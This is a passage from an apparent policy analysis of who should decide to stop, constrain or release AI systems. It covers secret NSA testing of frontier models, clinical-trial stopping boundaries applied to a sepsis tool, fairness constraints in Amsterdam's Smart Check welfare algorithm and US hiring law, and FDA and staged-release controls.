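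Many regulators both write standards and apply them, but secrecy makes the combination more troubling here. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's judgement. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that it sets out no public appeal procedure. In September 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit amid complaints that the government had disclosed little about its testing.

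The process may also have larger consequences than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, out of public view, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A developer in that position would want to know which threshold its model had crossed and whether a rival's model had crossed it too.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the most capable models for these dangers. Hickok accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says a delay before release could give defenders a "cybersecurity window of opportunity". These arguments strongly support letting the NSA run secret tests, but give much weaker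 support for letting its director alone set the threshold and decide the verdict.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily resist pressure from a developer than from the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

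### The clinical-trial monitoring board

Medicine has the most developed system for deciding when accumulating evidence justifies a stop. Most large trials of serious treatments have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board. Its members are usually clinicians and statisticians with no financial stake in the treatment and no part in running the trial.

Before the board sees any results, it agrees a charter with the trial's sponsor. The charter sets out when the board will meet, which data it will see, who may attend and what results would lead it to recommend stopping. A separate statistician then prepares reports that compare the treatment groups. The board can see which group received the treatment, while the sponsor, the doctors and the patients usually cannot. This keeps early results from influencing how doctors treat patients or whom they enrol.

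The board normally recommends a stop rather than ordering one. Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, it advises the sponsor, which makes the decision. But a sponsor that ignored a safety warning would have to answer to ethics committees and to the regulator, which can itself halt a trial. The board's advice carries weight partly because these other bodies have binding powers.

In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. By 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking either of two such drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. That year the trial's sponsor, a US government institute, followed the trial board's recommendation and stopped giving patients the two drugs. The drugs had done well on the metric doctors were using,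 so it took a trial that counted deaths to show that they were killing people.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Each time a board looks at the data, it has another chance to be misled by a run of bad luck. Statisticians measure a difference between groups with a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by the amount it typically varies by chance. If there is no real difference, a single look gives a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

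With five evenly spaced looks and a limit of 1.96 at each, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent expected from independent looks because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated. Ten looks raise the chance to about 19 percent, and someone who kept checking forever would eventually get a false alarm.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and comes down as data accumulate. For five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the limit at look *k* is

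z_k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data | Calculation | Stop if z is beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.04 × √5 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.04 × √2.5 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.04 × √1.67 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.04 × √1.25 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 × √1 | 2.04 |

Only an overwhelming difference stops the trial at the first look. At the last look, the limit is close to the usual 1.96, so the board gives up little of its ability to detect a real effect.

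Suppose a hospital expects its sepsis tool to catch 60 percent of cases and checks its performance after every 100 cases. In the first batch, the tool catches 48. The shortfall is 0.12 and its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049, which gives a z-score of 2.45. A hospital using the limit of 1.96 would suspend the tool, but one using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would keep using it. If the second batch is just as bad, the z-score for both batches combined reaches 3.46, which exceeds the boundary's limit of 3.23 at that check, and the hospital suspends the tool. Waiting kept the hospital from suspending the tool over what could have been bad luck, but the tool missed 52 patients in the second batch when the hospital expected it to miss 40. Because waiting can harm patients in this way, trial boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping over harm than for stopping over benefit.

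### Where the analogy fails

A clinical trial has a planned end, so its statisticians can divide a fixed risk of a false alarm among a known number of interim checks. A hospital may run a sepsis tool indefinitely, so a stopping threshold designed for five checks can't keep the lifetime risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The hospital could instead set an acceptable rate of false alarms per year.

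A trial also tests one treatment, whereas a provider can update an AI model at any time. If the hospital starts counting again after every update, it may never collect enough data to cross a boundary. If it combines data across versions, a long good record can hide a fault in the newest one. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the model unchanged throughout their study, but a hospital that depends on its provider's updates may be unable to do that.

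Most deployed systems have no control group either. The researchers who compared Epic's two versions wanted to run both silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. The alerts can also distort the measurement. A doctor who responds to one may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can appear correct because of the response it prompted. The study found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests that this distortion was small there.

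A trial board also has a statistician whose job is to bring it the results, whereas outsiders who want to know how an AI system is performing usually have to ask the provider or the deployer. For some frontier models, the feared harm is a single catastrophe, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, so there may be no smaller failures to count before it happens.

### Weighing harm against the cost of stopping

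The O'Brien–Fleming boundary limits how often someone stops a sound system by mistake, but it takes no account of what either mistake would cost. A simple cost rule does. Stop when

probability of harm × harm avoided > cost of stopping

The rule resembles a test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the injury's severity. Dividing the burden of a stop by the severity of the harm it would avoid gives the lowest probability of harm that justifies the stop.

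Imagine that a hospital changes its laboratory software and its staff begin overriding far more sepsis alerts. The hospital must decide whether to suspend the alert tool for four weeks. If the tool is faulty, leaving it on will delay treatment for 30 patients. Suspending it will do as much harm as delaying treatment for 14 patients, because warnings will be lost and staff will spend time on manual checks. Suspension is justified if the probability of a fault is above 14/30, or 47 percent. Four possible holders of the power to suspend the tool might reason as follows from these invented figures.

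| Who decides | Probability of a fault | Harm avoided | Expected harm | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse who has seen several missed cases | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 14 | Stop |
| A hospital committee with only the override figures | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 14 | Carry on |
| A regulator with similar reports from other hospitals | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 14 | Stop |
| A provider that counts lost sales and only the harm it may have to pay for | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 20 | Carry on |

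The nurse, the committee and the regulator disagree only about the probability, so sharing what they know could help them agree. The provider agrees with the committee about the probability but counts different costs and harms, so more evidence might not change its decision. A law making it liable for all 30 delayed treatments would bring its figures closer to everyone else's.

The answer also depends on how quickly the hospital can test its model, because a shorter suspension delays fewer treatments and can be justified on much weaker evidence. Suppose one week is enough to find and repair any fault, which would otherwise have done harm for all four weeks. The suspension now does harm equivalent to 3.5 delayed treatments and, if there is a fault, still prevents harm equivalent to 30. A 12 percent probability of a fault is therefore enough to justify it, so the cautious committee, which puts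 the probability at 30 percent, should now stop the tool as well.

The rule that a model should be withdrawn when the expected harm exceeds the cost of withdrawal is very hard to apply to frontier models. Suppose withdrawing a model for a week would cost $10 million and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the probability of disaster is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model should be withdrawn. If it is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million and the model should stay in service. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the decision may depend almost entirely on whose estimate is used.

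### Self-judging triggers

If only the provider in the hospital example could stop the tool, the trigger would be self-judging, a term from treaty law. A trade agreement may let a state take measures that "it considers necessary" for its security, and states have argued that nobody else may review that judgement.

AI rules often let the party that would have to stop judge whether it must. In the EU, for instance, a deployer's duty to suspend depends on what the deployer has reason to believe. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. A developer can therefore choose the metric, set the threshold and judge the result.

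A numerical threshold doesn't solve the problem if the same party does the measuring. Suppose hospitals' contracts with Epic had required suspension if the model's AUC fell below 0.75. The model would have stayed on under Epic's measurement but been suspended under that of Wong and colleagues. To be enforceable, the contracts would also have had to define sepsis, specify how to determine its time of onset, list any exclusions and name who would do the test.

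Self-judging triggers have the advantage that the people running a system can act on what they see without persuading anyone else. An external trigger may also discourage them from checking how well the system works. If a hospital knows that a poor result will force it to switch off a tool it depends on, it may decide not to measure the tool's performance at all, unless the rule also requires measurement.

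One way to keep the advantages is to separate the measurement from the decision, as clinical trials do. An outside tester could report whether a system had crossed its threshold, and the hospital or developer could still decide what to do. If it kept the system running, it would have to give a regulator written reasons. Treaty law has moved in a similar direction. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review whether an international emergency existed, but left the state considerable freedom to judge what the emergency required.

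Some frontier developers have accepted part of this approach. Perez reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it. These evaluators could challenge a company's measurements, but they could stop a model only if the company or the law gave them that power.

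## Equity constraints: who chooses them and who enforces them

A system can meet its overall target while serving one group much worse than another. Suppose 80 percent of a hospital's sepsis patients belong to group A and 20 percent to group B. An alert tool that catches 65 percent of cases in group A and 40 percent in group B catches 60 percent overall, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall rate might pass it. An equity constraint would expose the gap, but someone must first decide what has to be equal across the groups.

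### The main constraints

For example, a city that uses a program to choose which welfare applications its staff investigate could limit any of these differences between groups.

| Constraint | What must match between groups | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all applicants whom the program flags | Groups that officials have singled out in the past |
| Equal error rates | The share of sound applications wrongly flagged, and the share of faulty ones caught | People who have done nothing wrong |
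| Equal meaning of a score | The share of flags that turn out to be right | People whom the city might otherwise investigate on weaker evidence than others |

Anyone with a list of the flags can calculate selection rates. The other two constraints also require knowing which applications were faulty, and a city usually knows that only where somebody has investigated. If investigators looked harder at one group in the past, they will have found more faults there, and that skew will carry over into both measures. This is the best argument for equal selection rates. But to make the rates match, a city may have to investigate sound applications in one group or ignore faulty ones in another.

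### Why someone has to choose

A city generally can't satisfy all of these constraints at once. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's applications that are faulty. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of faulty applications the program flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound applications it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applications that are faulty.

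The identity follows from counting flags. The program correctly flags a fraction TPR × p of all applications. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the fraction wrongly flagged by the fraction that are sound, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates (p), their false-positive rates must differ. The figures below use a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

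| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty applications | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 80 |
| Sound applications | 600 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but applicants with sound applications are more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated in group A as in the other group.

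The city could hold the false-positive rate at 10 percent and PPV at 0.6 in both groups. The program would then catch only 22.5 percent of the faulty applications in group A, compared with 60 percent in group B. Or the city could equalise both error rates, so that the program catches 60 percent of faulty applications and flags 20 percent of sound ones in each group. Then 67 percent of the flags in group A would be right, but only 43 percent in group B. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or the program never flags a sound application.

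The dispute over COMPAS scores in criminal courts was about which equity constraint to impose. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and about 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The two sides were defending different constraints, and a court could not have chosen between them by collecting more data on the same program.

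### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government made such a choice for Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports gives the fullest account in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation for which the city handed over its code and documents. Smart Check scored each new application using 15 pieces of information and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a problem in a higher share of them. The 15 items did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them.

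The first version of the model gave these results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| All applicants wrongly flagged (false-positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

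The city chose to equalise the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row as too much about the efficiency of the predictions and too little about their effect on vulnerable groups.

That choice still left a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with sound applications. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, and about 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false-positive share to the Dutch level, the program would still have wrongly flagged 34 percent of sound non-Dutch applications, compared with 26 percent of sound Dutch ones. The base rates are doubtful because they come from past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff had labelled cases subjectively.

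To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of past cases in training. They gave more weight to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and less to their sound ones, and did the reverse for people with non-Western nationalities. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal. But the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly and for whom nobody had set a constraint.

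The city then used the corrected model on real applications in a pilot that ended in August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a faulty application barely changed. According to the city's more favourable project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

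Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged about 7 percent of the welfare population. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations, and raising it could have prevented them, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

Welfare recipients had a formal voice in the project through the Participatieraad, an advisory council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. The developers presented the program to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and thought the program would use too much personal data for the few irregularities it would uncover. The developers removed some variables that might be discriminatory and went ahead with the pilot.

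In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher the team had asked for advice, also recommended ending the program. Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped it that month because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city had already discontinued the Participatieraad at the start of that year.

The recipients' council had reached the same conclusion 20 months before the alderman, but it could only advise. If the city had followed its advice, applicants in the pilot would not have been subjected to a faulty program, but nobody would have learned how the corrected model behaved in practice. The alderman's test of certainty also left out a drawback of stopping. Human caseworkers took over again, and their earlier decisions had been biased too, with women more likely than men to be wrongly investigated.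 A fairer test would have compared the program with the caseworkers, but the program had replaced them entirely during the pilot, so the city had no current figures on their decisions.

### The four-fifths rule and federal policy

Amsterdam set its own constraint. In the United States, the best-known one comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for all kinds of hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer's screening software passes 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the women's rate is about 67 percent of the men's. The software would need to pass 48 women to meet the 80 percent threshold.

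The rule has always been a rule of thumb. Passing two of five women and three of five men gives the same ratio of 0.67, but a sample that small proves almost nothing. A failed test also does not require an employer to stop using the software. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employer can defend a tool with a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group, whatever the intent) by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that does less harm.

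Federal agencies are now giving up this kind of enforcement. A 2025 executive order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's technical guidance on hiring algorithms is no longer on its website. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact rules, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. On 31 July the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis.

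The EEOC has also moved to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review described an official agenda that projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, though the EEOC had not yet issued the rule. The four-fifths rule remains in the guidelines until a rescission takes effect, but the EEOC, which wrote much of it, has little intention of using it.

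Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers will still face it if the guidelines are withdrawn. Rejected applicants can sue without the EEOC's help. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over proceed collectively against Workday, a hiring software provider, under the separate age discrimination law. Federal enforcement of equity constraints is therefore shifting from agencies to private plaintiffs, who must learn that a program rejected them before they can challenge it.

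### What a failed test leads to

Several newer laws deal with automated decisions directly, but few of them turn a measured disparity into a reason to stop.

| Law | Status | Limit on disparity | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | None | The employer publishes it and may keep using the tool |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Duties start on 1 January 2027; enforcement was suspended in October 2026 | None | No test required; a person may request human review |
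| Illinois's HB 3773 | In effect since January 2026 | No discriminatory effect, with no figure given | Liability under state civil rights law |
| Federal health-care rule on decision tools | Issued in 2024, with compliance due by May 2025 | None | The hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |
| Title VII | In force, with federal agencies in retreat | No unjustified disparate impact | The employer must justify the tool or risk a court order |

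New York City law forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has notified candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum for it. An employer that skips the audit must stop using the tool, but one whose audit finds a ratio of 0.67 may keep using it after publishing the figure. The published figure could help an applicant bring a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

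Many employers seem to have decided that New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools doesn't apply to their software. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell, because each employer judges for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in decisions to fall under the law.

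The city has done little to check compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found very few problems, but the state auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's complaints line. Most never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations.

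Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops both requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From January 2027, companies that use automated tools in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans or public benefits must notify people. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and request a review by a person with the authority to override the result, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

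A successful review helps only one person, as Adam Hart's override of a sepsis alert did. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general telling businesses that enforcement would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that this promise doesn't bind anyone and asked for at least 12 months to comply.

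Even that enforcement may be delayed. The AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 act, and the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October 2026.

Illinois has the clearest binding constraint among these state and city laws. Its civil rights law bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. The state postponed its detailed rules in June 2026, so employers have no official method for measuring whether they comply (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

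In health care, the 2024 federal rule covers tools such as sepsis alerts. It requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital can meet both duties without deciding how large a gap in missed cases between groups would make it switch a tool off. A tool can also treat groups very differently without using any of these characteristics as an input, as Smart Check did.

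### A constraint enforced by a court

The delivery company Deliveroo lost a discrimination case over its Italian ranking system even though nobody had set a numerical limit. The system, which riders knew as Frank, ranked them by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at peak times. Higher-ranked riders could book the next week's shifts earlier, which left the others fewer hours to choose from. A rider who failed to cancel at least 24 hours ahead lost points, whatever the reason.

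Three unions took Deliveroo to court in Bologna over its system for ranking riders. On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that the system discriminated indirectly, because it treated riders who were on strike or ill the same as riders who simply chose not to work. Deliveroo argued that the ranking didn't consider why riders were absent. But the company already made exceptions for accidents at work and faults in its app, which persuaded the court that it had chosen to ignore other reasons.

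The rule that produced the harm was visible, so the judge did not need a statistical comparison of error rates. Italian law also allowed the unions to sue without naming an individual victim, which matters when riders can't see how the company ranks them. Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. It had already replaced the booking system about two months before the ruling, so the judgment compensated for past discrimination and served as a warning to other companies, but did not shut down a system still in use.

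### Who should choose

Choosing between constraints means deciding who should bear the harm from a program's mistakes. Legislatures have the same democratic claim to that choice as to setting metrics, and their decisions bind companies that would never adopt a constraint voluntarily. But a legislature can't sensibly pick one formula for hiring, lending and sepsis care. It may also change its mind before a law takes effect, as Colorado's did.

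A regulator could set a different constraint for each use. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil rights law already sets the right test for any hiring tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The EEOC began applying that test to AI under her leadership but has since turned away from it. A constraint that rests on agency guidance can therefore disappear with a change of government, while one in a statute can at least still be enforced through private lawsuits.

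Deployers know most about what happens to people after a program flags them. Amsterdam chose its measure by considering what a needless investigation does to a family, and few legislators would have considered that much detail. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) advises public agencies to adopt "no-go criteria", conditions under which they would reject an AI system, when deciding whether to use one. It describes a fraud-detection system that California's employment department bought during the pandemic, which led to the invalidation of 1.1 million benefit claims, more than half of them legitimate. A limit on wrongful flags, agreed beforehand, could have given officials grounds to stop much sooner. However, the deployer could later relax that limit, as it could any internal rule.

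One reason to involve affected people is that others misjudge what they want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research in which people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when paid to guess accurately. Offering recipients a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Still, a council of recipients could easily have overlooked the parents whom Amsterdam's correction harmed, because the people most affected by a constraint may not know it until someone measures the results.

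These strengths suggest a division of the work. The legislature would prohibit unjustified disparities and require measurement, and the deployer would propose a constraint and a limit for each system. A regulator would approve or reject the proposal after hearing from the people affected. If those people could also demand a new review, with written reasons for any refusal, their advice would be harder to set aside than the Participatieraad's was. None of the US laws described above works this way. Perez observes that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose but don't confer powers to interrupt a system.

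### Do constraints cost accuracy?

Adding a constraint to the most accurate possible model can't make it more accurate on the same data, and may make it less accurate. In the worked example, equalising false-positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable meant missing more than three-quarters of the faulty applications in one group. If each missed case does serious harm, as with sepsis, missing so many is a strong reason to choose a different constraint.

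A prediction's accuracy is measured against a recorded outcome, which may be a poor guide to what people care about. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Selecting patients by how sick they were would have raised the Black share of those picked automatically from 18 to 47 percent. The disparity came from predicting the wrong outcome, so correcting it would also have made the program better at finding the patients who needed extra care.

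Amsterdam's program did worse after its developers corrected it for bias, but the low threshold could account for much of the decline, which weakens the evidence for a trade-off. Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it claims that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, Chouldechova's identity rules out meeting every constraint exactly, but a model that makes fewer mistakes for everyone can still narrow several gaps at once.

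### Can a constraint itself be unlawful?

The Justice Department argues that disparate-impact guidelines pressure employers into racial discrimination, because the surest way to avoid liability for unequal results is to hire with race in mind. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, offers some support for this. New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would have made it liable.

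Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies reply that the majority in *Ricci* showed how to apply both prohibitions together. According to Husch Blackwell, they criticise the Justice Department for relying on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The department also proposes treating hiring tests as "presumptively job-related", which would leave very few disparate-impact claims that plaintiffs could win. The department's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts, so judges will have to settle the dispute.

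An employer's legal risk depends on how it enforces its constraint. Title VII forbids using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, so an employer can't lawfully correct a ratio of 0.67 by lowering the pass mark for women. The risk is much lower if the employer removes a question unrelated to the job from every applicant's test before anyone takes it. Amsterdam's method of weighting past cases by nationality falls somewhere between the two. It applied one model and one threshold to everyone, but the developers had used people's nationality to build the model. A US employer that did the same with race could expect a legal challenge.

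## Control over when a system may be released

Developers have the strongest reason to fix a missed target or unequal error rates while someone else can still block their product's release. Control over release takes several forms, which differ in who must supply the evidence and what happens if the authority never decides.

| Form of control | Who has to prove something | If the authority does nothing | Example |
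|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer | The system stays off the market | FDA review of AI medical devices |
| Notice with a waiting period | The developer files evidence, then the authority must find grounds to object | The system goes ahead when the period ends | US drug trials |
| Staged permit | The developer, at each stage | The system stays at its present stage, unless the permit lets it advance automatically | Utah's pilot of AI prescribing |
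| Voluntary delay | Nobody | The developer releases when it likes | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at least on paper |

The default when a regulator does not act can matter as much as the standard of evidence it applies. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after its maker applied, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A busier reviewer might have let the deadline pass, and the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

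### How the FDA controls timing

A company usually needs the FDA's permission before it can sell AI software as a medical device. Most AI devices go through 510(k) review, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. The FDA has target times for its reviews, but a company can't start selling a product just because the FDA has missed one.

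Prior approval protects patients only from products that require it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis, through De Novo review. The original Epic model never needed such a review, so neighbouring hospitals may use sepsis tools of which only one has passed a federal examination. The 510(k) route also requires only that a tool be equivalent to an older one, which can be established without showing that either helps patients.

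By contrast, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The FDA can also put a hold on a trial already under way. It must have grounds, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, and must explain them in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial can't resume until the agency lifts the hold.

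Treating trials more leniently than sales is reasonable because a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have consented and whom researchers watch closely. A product on sale can reach anyone, and often nobody tracks its failures.

Makers of AI devices want to keep changing them, a difficulty that drugs mostly don't present. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. If every retraining meant months of review, a company might leave an outdated model in hospitals to avoid the paperwork. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and the expected benefits and risks.

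For example, the maker of a sepsis tool could propose to retrain its model every year on recent patient records. The plan might allow each new version into hospitals without a new submission if it catches at least 60 percent of cases in a fixed set of test records and no patient group's rate is more than five percentage points below the average. Versions that fail this test would stay out of hospitals, as would versions with changes the plan didn't mention, such as extending the tool to children.

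Under a change plan, the FDA approves the test that every update must pass instead of approving each update. This saves time for both the FDA and the company, but the company usually runs the test and decides whether its own model has passed. An update could also pass and still work badly if the test records date from before a change in the hospital wards, like the one the pandemic brought to Michigan.

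### A hundred patients, then five hundred

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to an October report in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

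In the first of these stages, no patient gets a treatment until the physician approves it. From the 101st patient on, the treatment goes out first, and the physician can correct a mistake only after it has reached a patient. In the sampling stage, the physician may never see the mistake. If the system made one bad decision a week and the physician checked a tenth of all prescriptions, it would take ten weeks on average for the physician to see one.

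As a statistical rule of thumb, if no errors occur in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). A clean record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with a serious error in 3 percent of cases, and a clean record over 500 with one in 0.6 percent. Those rates may be tolerable for acne creams but would be far too high for blood thinners, so the short list of treatments probably contributes as much to safety as the physician's checks.

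Staged release suits products whose early mistakes are small, visible and independent of one another. California's driverless-car permits follow a similar logic. Staged release is less reassuring for a system that works well until somebody deliberately misuses it, because the first few hundred well-behaved users would reveal very little about how it could be misused.

### Executive Order 14409

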